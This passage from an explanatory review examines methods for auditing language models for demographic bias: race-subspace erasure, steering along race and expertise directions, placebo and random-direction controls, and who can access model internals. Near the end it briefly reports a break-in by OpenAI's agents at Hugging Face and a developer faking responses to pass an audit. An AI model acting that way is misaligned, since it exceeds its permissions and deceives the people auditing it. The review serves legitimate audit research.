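They then erased race in two ways. One replaced the part of the activations in the subspace with its average over all races, and the other removed that part. The table gives the results for Gemma.

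| Edit | Admissions: bias score | Black / White accepted | Hiring: bias score | Black / White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 49.75% / 62.00% | 8.55 | 62.00% / 69.50% |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.75 | 62.75% / 57.50% | 5.31 | 67.50% / 66.00% |
| Race subspace removed | 2.60 | 63.75% / 62.25% | 0 | 0% / 0% |
| Random subspace removed | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0% / 0% |
| All dimensions averaged | 11.94 | 48.00% / 61.25% | 29.30 | 37.25% / 33.50% |

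Averaging reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It also overcorrected in admissions, where Gemma went from favouring White applicants over Black applicants by 12 points to favouring Black applicants by 5. LLaMA's score fell by 32% in admissions, but the researchers couldn't reduce its bias in hiring.

The random removal made Gemma reject everyone, so it can't serve as a baseline. Averaging all the dimensions is a better control. It barely reduced the bias in admissions and made it worse in hiring, which suggests that averaging the race subspace did more than blur the activations. Averaging a random subspace of the same size would have been a closer control, but the paper doesn't include it.

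Nguyen and Tan then tested whether a subspace learned from admissions prompts written as prose worked on other prompts. On hiring prompts, averaging reduced Gemma's score from 7.28 to 2.67. Removing a random subspace also reduced it, to 3.95, and the model still worked, so the race subspace can explain only part of the improvement. When the application was a bulleted list, averaging reduced acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging every dimension worked about as well as averaging the race subspace. LLaMA's subspace transferred even less well.

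The list prompt also changed the admission standard. It described the university as accepting 20% of applicants instead of 1%, and told the model to "consider carefully" instead of to be very selective. The failure may therefore have come more from this change than from the bullet points.

### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

The two studies differ in almost every part of the procedure.

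| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, with 12 to 27 billion parameters | Two, with 2 and 3 billion |
| Training data | 116 varied decision scenarios | Many applications in one prompt format per task |
| What the method fits | Difference between group averages | Changes in the yes-or-no decision |
| Size of the edit | One direction per attribute | 500 or 1,000 dimensions |
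| Place of the edit | All tokens and layers | Last token, one layer |
| Groups | Black and White | Asian, Black, Latino and White |

The training data are a likely reason for the difference. Details of wording tend to average out over 116 scenarios, while a subspace trained on one format can include features that predict the decision only in that format. Karvonen and Marks knew of the earlier transfer problem and deliberately took their directions from material other than the résumés.

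The results may also differ because the methods are fitted to different things. At the last token, the model combines the applicant's race with everything else that affects the answer. A 500-dimensional subspace trained to reproduce decisions there could easily contain part of the decision rule, which would explain why removing it made Gemma reject every job applicant. An edit at every token acts on the name before the model combines it with the qualifications. Larger models may also represent race more consistently. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their contributions are unknown.

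The headline figures also make the contrast look larger than it is, because Karvonen and Marks report average gaps, while Nguyen and Tan's score counts every disagreement. On the first measure, averaging moved Gemma's hiring gap from 7.5 points in favour of White applicants to 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants, a larger improvement than the 38% drop in the bias score.

### Information that survives

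Linear erasure can leave the attribute in a nonlinear form. Suppose one number in the activations is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women, and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, but a rule that checks whether the number differs from zero identifies every woman. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use such a rule.

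Nonlinear classifiers can often recover an attribute after linear classifiers no longer can. After the 35 rounds of editing that left linear classifiers unable to recover gender, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the edited word embeddings, and it recovered gender 85.0% of the time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports 96.3% on word embeddings edited with LEACE, where random guessing would give 50%.

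Newer methods do better on this test. On a collection of short biographies, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduced the accuracy of three kinds of nonlinear classifier to within 0.6 to 3.1 points of always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers could still identify the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. But a fourth kind of classifier might still detect gender, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier while leaving the rest of the activations intact. An auditor also has to put the edited activations back into the model, which is impossible if the method returns fewer numbers than it received. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that one nonlinear method may do this.

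An unchanged gap after linear erasure therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the attribute, because the model may be using it in a form that the edit didn't remove.

Another kind of leak appears when the attribute is correlated with the decision. Suppose 70% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants in a bank's records have good credit, and a linear score is 10 points higher for good credit than for bad. If race had no other effect on the score, White applicants would average 7 points and Black applicants 3. To make the averages equal, as linear erasure requires, the edit must introduce a 4-point penalty for White applicants relative to Black applicants with the same credit. Average scores then no longer differ by race overall, but they do among applicants with good credit, so race can still be inferred from the scores in that group.

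*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for an attribute and a task with two categories each. If the two are associated, any edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each task category destroys the linear signal for the task. The paper confirms the problem in image embeddings, including those of hospital X-rays. After LEACE, the presence of a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's alternative method equalises the averages within each category and leaves in place the information that the task itself gives about the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier done something similar by training each probe on people from a single profession.

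An auditor can avoid the association by learning the direction from paired inputs, where each file appears under names from both groups. Both groups then have the same credit histories, so the averages differ only because of the name.

Retraining can also bring a gap back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how often a classifier identified the correct profession for women and men in each profession. The typical difference between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. Gender information that remained among people in the same profession could explain this rise. A company that erases an attribute and then fine-tunes the model has to repeat the audit.

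### Damage to related attributes

Erasure can also remove too much. A probe for gender may put weight on features that correlate with gender, such as profession, and removing the probe's direction then damages those features too. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that this happened even in a setup designed to help the probe learn only the intended attribute. Yan and colleagues had the same problem in chat recommendations, where selective removal worked for some models and attributes but not others.

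In an audit, this creates a false positive that comparison with a random direction can't detect. If a race direction includes some information about income, erasing that direction could change loan decisions even if the model ignores race, while erasing a random direction would not. Elazar and colleagues devised a second control for this, in which they gave the erased property back to the model as a separate input and retrained the later layers. Word accuracy fully recovered when they restored parts of speech but reached only 73.8% when they restored grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles must have removed other information too.

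Retraining a large model for each audit would take a lot of compute. The auditor can instead train probes for income, occupation and credit history before and after the edit, and test whether the decisions still respond to those variables. The auditor could also erase an income direction and compare the results.

Avitan and colleagues try to prevent the damage. They observe that activations from real text occupy a small part of the possible range, and argue that edits that move an activation outside that part are more likely to harm other information. For each activation it edits, their method finds the nearest activations from real text, changes the activation only in directions in which those neighbours vary, and limits the size of each step. Adding this procedure to earlier erasure methods hid the attribute better, with little extra damage to other attributes.

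### Equal rates and worse decisions

In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, removing the race subspace gave Gemma a perfect bias score of zero because it rejected every applicant. Some prompt instructions had the same result. When told that affirmative action should not affect the decision, Gemma rejected everyone in both tasks and again scored zero. Judged by bias score alone, these would be the best remedies in the study.

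Mistral's case is less extreme and easier to miss. Under Meta's description, its interview rate was 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, and the edit lowered its overall rate by 6.8 points. If White candidates had kept their old rate and Black candidates had dropped to it, the overall rate would have fallen by about 5.5 points. The edit therefore seems to have closed the gap mainly by rejecting Black candidates the model had previously accepted, without accepting more White candidates. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether those candidates deserved an interview, which can't be checked because the résumés aren't labelled with correct decisions.

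The exam scores can't settle this either, because a model can still answer chemistry questions after the edit and yet become worse at judging résumés. An audit of a remedy should report each group's acceptance rate before and after the edit, and count how many decisions changed in each direction. It should also include some cases where the correct decision is known, such as loans with a known repayment history, or applicants who are clearly qualified or unqualified.

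### When erasure measures bias and when it only removes it

If the auditor can change the cue in the text, erasure adds little to the measurement. A paired-input test that varies the name already measures how much the decisions depend on it. If erasing race removes the difference in decisions, the auditor gains a possible remedy and some evidence about where in the model the effect arises, but the estimate of the bias stays the same. For a lender whose files signal race only through the name, deleting the name would be a simpler remedy and wouldn't require access to the weights.

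Erasure is useful when an auditor can't change the attribute in the text without changing something else. An auditor can't replace Howard University on a résumé with a college that has the same reputation but no association with Black students, or change an applicant's dialect without changing their words. Erasing a race direction learned from names leaves those details in the file and tests whether their effect depends on race. If decisions change, that is evidence that it does, provided that a random edit of the same size to the model's representations has less effect and the model still works and uses legitimate information as before.

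The same comparison can detect effects that cancel out in the average. If erasing race changes 60 loan decisions in 1,000 and matched random edits change about 10, race influences some of those decisions even when the two groups have equal approval rates. The auditor can then read those 60 files to see which applicants gain and which lose.

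## When the outputs look fair and the internal audit does not

A paired-input test and an internal audit of the same model can give different results. In the credit and judicial audits by Cyberey and colleagues, steering usually indicated more bias than changing the text did. The difference was starker in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann. Gemma-3 approved almost the same share of applications under both groups of names, but in one test, pushing its activations along a race direction turned nearly every approval into a denial. The researchers, whose paper is a preliminary draft, conclude that auditing outputs alone is not enough.

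### How equal the approval rates were

Gemma's approval rates of 27.27% and 27.13% differ by 0.13 percentage points, because the name reversed 12 decisions in one direction and 10 in the other. For paired data with a gap this small, the standard error is approximately the square root of the number of changed pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

√22 / 1,500 = 0.0031, or 0.31 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 0.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7 points. At the upper end, for every 100,000 Black applicants, a lender would deny a net 700 whom it would have approved under a White-associated name. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the study used only 15 names per group, so each name appears in about 100 applications.

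To detect shifts too small to change a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the margin, which is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny". They ran regressions that let the racial gap vary by credit score range and controlled for income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They found no significant difference in approvals or margins between the two groups of names. This is better evidence of equal treatment than the approval rates alone. But the files contained little besides financial details and lacked the realistic context that revealed a bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

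### Turning approvals into denials

For the steering test, Tripathy and Buckmann randomly selected 100 of the pairs. Gemma had approved 32 of these applications under the White-associated name and 31 under the Black-associated one. At every second layer, they used the average difference between the two versions as a race vector. They then added or subtracted 5 to 40 times this vector to push an application towards the Black or the White average.

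| Applications | Pushed towards | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Black average | Nearly all 32 became denials at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| White-associated name, denied | Black average | No significant number became approvals |
| Black-associated name, denied | White average | No significant number became approvals |
| Black-associated name, approved | White average | Apparently much less effect, but the draft is unclear |

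The researchers interpret the asymmetry as a hidden bias against Black applicants that a paired-input test can't detect. Some of the asymmetry may come from how far the applications were from the cut-off. Gemma denied more than two-thirds of them, and some had credit scores in the lowest range, 300 to 349. Turning a very weak application into an approval takes a larger push than turning a borderline approval into a denial. A fairer comparison would match approvals and denials by their distance from the cut-off, which the draft doesn't do.

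The last row of the table matters most for ruling out the alternative explanation that any large push makes Gemma deny loans. The 31 Black approvals come from almost the same files as the 32 White ones, so they should be about equally easy to reverse. If they stayed approved after an equal push in the opposite direction, the direction must matter. According to the draft's introduction, steering had much less effect when the researchers reversed both the group and the direction. But in their detailed description, the researchers mention Black denials twice and never clearly report what happened to Black approvals.

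### A name swap has a strength of 1

The race vector is the average effect of the name swap, so adding it once moves an application's activations about as far as the swap does. Adding it 40 times, the strongest push used, moves them 40 times as far, which no name could do. At layer 24 the vector is about 1% as long as the activations, so the strongest push was about 40% as long. Those activations also represent the applicant's income, credit score and everything else in the prompt.

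The researchers tried no steering strength between 0 and 5, but their paired-input test corresponds to a strength of about 1. Of the 409 applications that Gemma approved under a White-associated name, it denied 12 (2.9%) under the Black-associated one. In the other direction, it denied 10 of 407 (2.5%). Swapping the name thus reversed about 3% of approvals in each direction, compared with nearly 100% at a steering strength of 40.

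These results don't contradict each other. Suppose that steering lowers each margin in proportion to its strength, that a strength of 40 is just enough to reverse the most secure approval, and that the margins of the approved applications are evenly spread between zero and that maximum. A strength of 1 would then reverse one approval in 40, or 2.5%. Since Gemma approves about 27% of applications, the resulting gap would be

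0.025 × 27% = 0.7 points

This is at the edge of the confidence interval for the measured gap, so the steering result is compatible with a small bias against Black applicants that the paired-input test could barely have detected. It is equally compatible with no bias, because a model's response to a very large change in its internal representations may be a poor guide to its response to a small one. If the rate of reversals stayed the same, testing about 14,000 pairs would reduce the margin of error to 0.2 points and help distinguish the two possibilities, provided the auditor also used more names.

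A strength of 40 seems unusually high compared with those in *Genesis Steering* (2026), which tested whether two 8-billion-parameter models would refuse or comply with a request. For a typical request, the models switched when the researchers added between 0.7 and 2.5 times the average difference between refusing and complying. Refusal is an easier target, because the researchers took the vector from the behaviour they wanted to change, whereas race is only one possible influence on a loan decision. Still, a small multiple can be enough when a vector strongly controls a decision.

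A multiple of the steering vector is also a poor unit for comparing models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. In the Qwen3 series, the unscaled vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, depending on the model. Larger models seemed easier to steer with these unscaled vectors, but the trend disappeared when the researchers measured steering strength as a share of the activations' length. They also found that the effect grew with strength only up to a point, then shrank as the steering degraded the output.

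Steering at 40% doesn't necessarily break a model, but it can't show how the model treats applicants now. To show that, the steering strength has to match the variation in real applications, as in the credit audit. If a name, a neighbourhood and a college together moved the activations by three times the race vector, the auditor should steer at strengths up to 3. The reversals at 40 show only that a sufficiently large change along this direction in Gemma's middle layers can alter its loan decisions.

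### The placebo vectors were shorter

The reversals might have come from differences between names in general rather than from race. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated placebo vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter than the race vector and reversed far fewer approvals.

The difference in length is good evidence that Gemma's activations distinguish the two groups of names, because averaging over many pairs mostly cancels out the peculiarities of individual names and leaves any consistent difference between the groups. But it also makes the steering comparison unfair, because the same multiple of a shorter vector moves the activations less. If a placebo vector were a fifth as long as the race vector, adding it 40 times would move the activations only as far as adding the race vector eight times. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report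 rescaling the placebos. *Genesis Steering* points out that longer vectors look more effective in such comparisons for a reason unrelated to their direction.

As with erasure, the race vector needs to be compared with placebos and random directions scaled to the same length. If these also reverse most approvals, the effect has little to do with race.

Wu and colleagues accepted that a direction controls a concept only if it passed three tests. A Paris direction had to make words about Paris more likely than words about a comparison city, the comparison city's direction had to have the opposite effect, and random directions had to have neither effect. By the same standard, pushing a mortgage model's internal representations towards the average for White applicants should have the opposite effect on approvals from pushing them towards the average for Black applicants. Gemma wouldn't meet this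 standard on the reported results, because pushing the representations of denied Black applicants towards the White average produced few approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann present this as evidence of a one-directional bias. Without a comparison with random directions of the same length, it could also mean that the push didn't act on race alone.

### The late layers and the search for a race feature

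The race vector keeps growing after layer 24, but steering in the late layers had little effect. To test whether the late vectors could still influence the decision, Tripathy and Buckmann added them at layer 24 instead. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They infer that Gemma keeps a strong racial signal in its late layers but has learned not to use it.

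This experiment has the same problem with vector length. The difference between the groups is only starting to grow at layer 24 and peaks at layer 46, so the layer 46 vector is longer, and the draft doesn't mention any rescaling. Ten times the layer 46 vector may be a bigger push than 40 times the layer 24 vector. The weak response in the late layers also has more ordinary explanations. The decision may be largely settled by then, with few layers left to act on the push, or the late race vector may be roughly at right angles to the decision, like the race direction under the rule x + y in the small mortgage model.

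The sharp drop in the racial difference at the last layer may be an effect of rescaling rather than the final safeguard the researchers describe. Models like Gemma rescale their activations after the last layer, and the software library the researchers used normally returns the rescaled numbers. The angle between the activations for the two versions of an application, which doesn't depend on their overall size, widened slightly in the last layer, whereas removing the racial difference should have narrowed it.

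It's also uncertain whether training taught Gemma to suppress a bias. The researchers tested the version of the model from before instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That version approved every application regardless of risk, so there was no racial gap to compare with. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from properties the model already had.

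*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compares models before and after such training. When an image left a person's gender unclear, some models answered "male" for a nurse, a florist or a preschool teacher, although their activations leaned female. The asymmetry existed before the training, and the training strengthened it. An output that conflicts with the activations is therefore not necessarily fairer, since an ambiguous picture supports neither "male" nor "female".

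Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for individual features that represent race. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise. At four layers, they used regressions to find the features that differed most between Black- and White-associated names in otherwise similar applications. None of these features had an apparent connection with race. The model may spread information about race over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. An auditor who searched only for a race feature would have missed the clear difference in the model's activations between the two groups of names.

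Tripathy and Buckmann also report that prompts and light retraining could bring out a bias against applicants with Black-associated names, so a lender should repeat its audit whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

### Different results in Qwen and Llama

The researchers repeated the main tests on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models approved the two groups of names at similar rates, while the racial difference inside each model grew from layer to layer. The steering results were much less consistent.

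In Qwen, steering worked best in the later layers and was most effective at reversing decisions for applicants with Black-associated names. The researchers call this the opposite of Gemma's asymmetry, but they don't say in the text whether pushing these applicants towards the White average mainly turned denials into approvals or approvals into denials. The first would mean that Qwen favours the White end of the direction, as Gemma seems to, and the second that it favours the Black end.

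Llama produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers, A and B, fell below 50%, so without that restriction the steered model would most likely have written something else. The researchers suggest that Llama's smaller size is the cause and caution that the result doesn't show that Llama is resistant to steering.

This failure can go unnoticed in any audit that forces a model to choose between fixed answers, because the software will record an approval or a denial even if steering has left the model unable to answer properly. An auditor should report the combined probability of the valid answers at each steering strength and discard the decisions where that probability drops sharply.

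### Estimates of a person's competence

Tripathy and Buckmann steered race directly. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested whether a person's group changes the model's estimate of their expertise, a possible intermediate step. They studied Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3 8B, first with users asking for professional advice and then with job applicants.

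Their direction for expertise is the difference in average activations between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by beginners. A user's expertise score is how far the activations at the end of the prompt lie along this direction. The prompts were 2,000 questions from 20 professions, each followed by a detail about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". To measure the output, they estimated the reading level of the answers from sentence length, word length and the share of unfamiliar words.

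The direction passed some sensible checks. Scores were higher for users in the relevant profession, and higher for adults than for children. In Gemma-2 9B and Llama, steering towards expertise also made the answers harder to read, and steering away made them easier.

The scores also differed by demographic group, but not in a consistent pattern. In Gemma-2 2B, they were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2 9B, they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating a relevant occupation reduced the differences in Gemma-2 2B and Llama but often increased them in Gemma-2 9B. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but it varied with income in all three models, so the output test also found a difference for income.

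Fuentes and Mueller conclude that output tests underestimate the demographic associations inside these models. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because it relies on reading level, and an answer can be incomplete or condescending at any reading level. A better output test might have found more. The internal scores are also hard to interpret. In the prompts without an occupation, the activations come from just after words such as "woman" or "Hispanic", so the score may reflect the associations of the word more than any judgement about the user. In the caption to the main results, Fuentes and Mueller also report no significant differences for gender and race, but they don't specify whether this refers to the expertise scores, the reading levels or both.

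For the hiring test, the researchers used 111 résumés for an IT job, each under names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. The table shows how steering along the expertise direction changed the share of candidates the models would hire.

| Model | No steering | Towards expert | Towards novice | Range across the four groups, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 49.6% | 74.6% | 24.8% | 46.9% to 50.5% |
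| Gemma-2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% | 76.6% to 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.3% | 98.9% | 41.2% | 94.6% to 95.5% |

An employer would want the decision to depend on expertise, so these changes would be evidence of bias only if a candidate's race or gender changed the expertise score. The main text says that the internal signals differed between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences. The figures in the appendix fit its conclusion better. In Gemma-2 2B, the average scores for Black and White candidates differ by about 0.01, while those for accepted and rejected candidates differ by 0.23.

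The researchers also built a second direction from résumés relevant or irrelevant to the job. In Gemma-2 9B, Black candidates scored slightly higher along it than White candidates (about 16.0 compared with 15.4), but the hiring rate was 78.4% for both groups. As reported, then, neither method found a clear racial difference in the hiring test. The output test wasn't very precise, though. For Gemma-2 2B, the confidence interval for each group's hiring rate extends about nine points either way, because the researchers didn't account for all four groups having the same résumés.

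Steering Llama towards expertise increased hiring, but the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. This is another reason for caution, because an auditor who only read the scores would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who only steered the model.

### Four combinations of results

Before comparing the two kinds of audit, the auditor has to decide what counts as an internal effect. A reasonable definition is that erasing the attribute, or steering it within the range found in real files, changes more decisions than random edits of the same size. A probe that detects the attribute does not meet this definition by itself, nor does a decision that reverses only when the steering is 40 times as large as the effect of a name.

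| Gap in the paired-input test? | Internal effect? | What this supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No sign of bias in this configuration, above the smallest gap the test could detect | Add realistic context, borderline cases and other cues |
| No | Yes | The attribute can affect decisions, but its effects may be small, rare or cancel out | Test more pairs near the cut-off and count reversals in each direction |
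| Yes | Yes | The cue changes decisions, at least partly through the direction tested | Erase the direction, then check the remaining gap and the quality of the decisions |
| Yes | No | The cue changes decisions, but by a route the internal audit missed | Try other layers and directions, and copy activations between the paired runs |

Gemma's mortgage decisions can't yet be placed in any row. The paired-input test found no gap, but nobody has reported the internal effect at a realistic strength compared with random directions of the same length. That experiment should come first, and it needs no new data because the researchers already have the race vector and the applications. They could also replace one White-associated name with another in the same 1,500 files. If about 22 decisions changed again, the original reversals would probably have little to do with race.

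If an internal effect appears without a gap in the outputs, the auditor can use the files whose decisions changed to design the next test. If those files come mostly from self-employed applicants, for example, the auditor can write more applications of this kind and submit each under both groups of names. A gap in this test would confirm the bias with ordinary text. In the credit audit, strongly gendered names similarly produced a gap that stating the applicant's gender had not.

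Equal outputs are also less reassuring when a company uses a model's internal representations directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* points out that image search, content ranking and automated screening systems increasingly take these representations as input. The later layers that kept the model's outputs equal then don't affect the decision, so the auditor has to run the paired-input test on the system that makes it.

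When the outputs differ but the internal audit finds nothing, the difference is still real, because only the cue differed between the inputs. The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer, or may have tested a direction that represents race when the model is responding to the prestige of a college. Copying activations from one run into the other can narrow this down. If the auditor copies all of them, the decision has to change. The auditor can then copy fewer layers and tokens at a time until the change disappears, which locates the effect without assuming that it lies along any particular direction.

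### Who can run an internal audit

Outsiders can rarely run an internal audit of a closed commercial model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can examine a model's weights and activations can search for failures more widely and understand their causes better. Cyberey and colleagues note that the paper didn't give a concrete procedure and offer their steering audit as one.

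Most outside evaluators still see only inputs and outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Typically, the developer has the weights and training data, a company that uses the model has its own prompts and logs, and a regulator who arrives after an incident has only the observable behaviour, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A bank that uses a closed model could therefore run a thorough paired-input test with its exact prompts, but it couldn't steer the model or erase race from the activations.

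Access to a model's internals may not help much in measuring the size of a gap between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data so that the gap between two groups' average predictions varied. They then trained other networks to estimate each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger estimating networks. The researchers explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. The classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers, so the figures may not apply to language models. The experiment also didn't test whether internal access helps to explain a gap or to predict one under a different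 prompt.

Access helped more when the developer might be dishonest. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Seeing the raw scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layers added about 0.11 more. A company that wants to pass a bias audit has a motive to swap responses in this way, and a paired-input test relies on the responses being genuine.

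Recent rules and proposals address outside access to AI models, but mostly because of risks other than discrimination. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to make such requirements more specific, and only the highest includes a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify companies' safety claims, and that this could undermine the EU's AI Act and new laws in California and New York. Its main concern is loss of human control over AI.

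The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set audit requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models. But outside investigators' access can be narrow even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved. Some companies are now considering embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much more access. Goyal and colleagues contrast them with a larger body of auditors who would have less access but more independence.

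A developer may be able to undergo a bias audit without handing over the model's weights, by running the auditor's code on its own computers and returning only the results. For a lending audit, these would include the number of decisions that changed at each steering strength, the same counts for random directions of equal size, and the combined probability of the valid answers. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the developer tested the model its customers use.

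Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone can inspect them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. But an audit of an open model can't replace an audit of a closed one. Although Google developed Gemma from the same research as its closed Gemini models, it would be risky to assume that the two respond to race in the same way. Tripathy and Buckmann got three different steering results from three open models of similar size.
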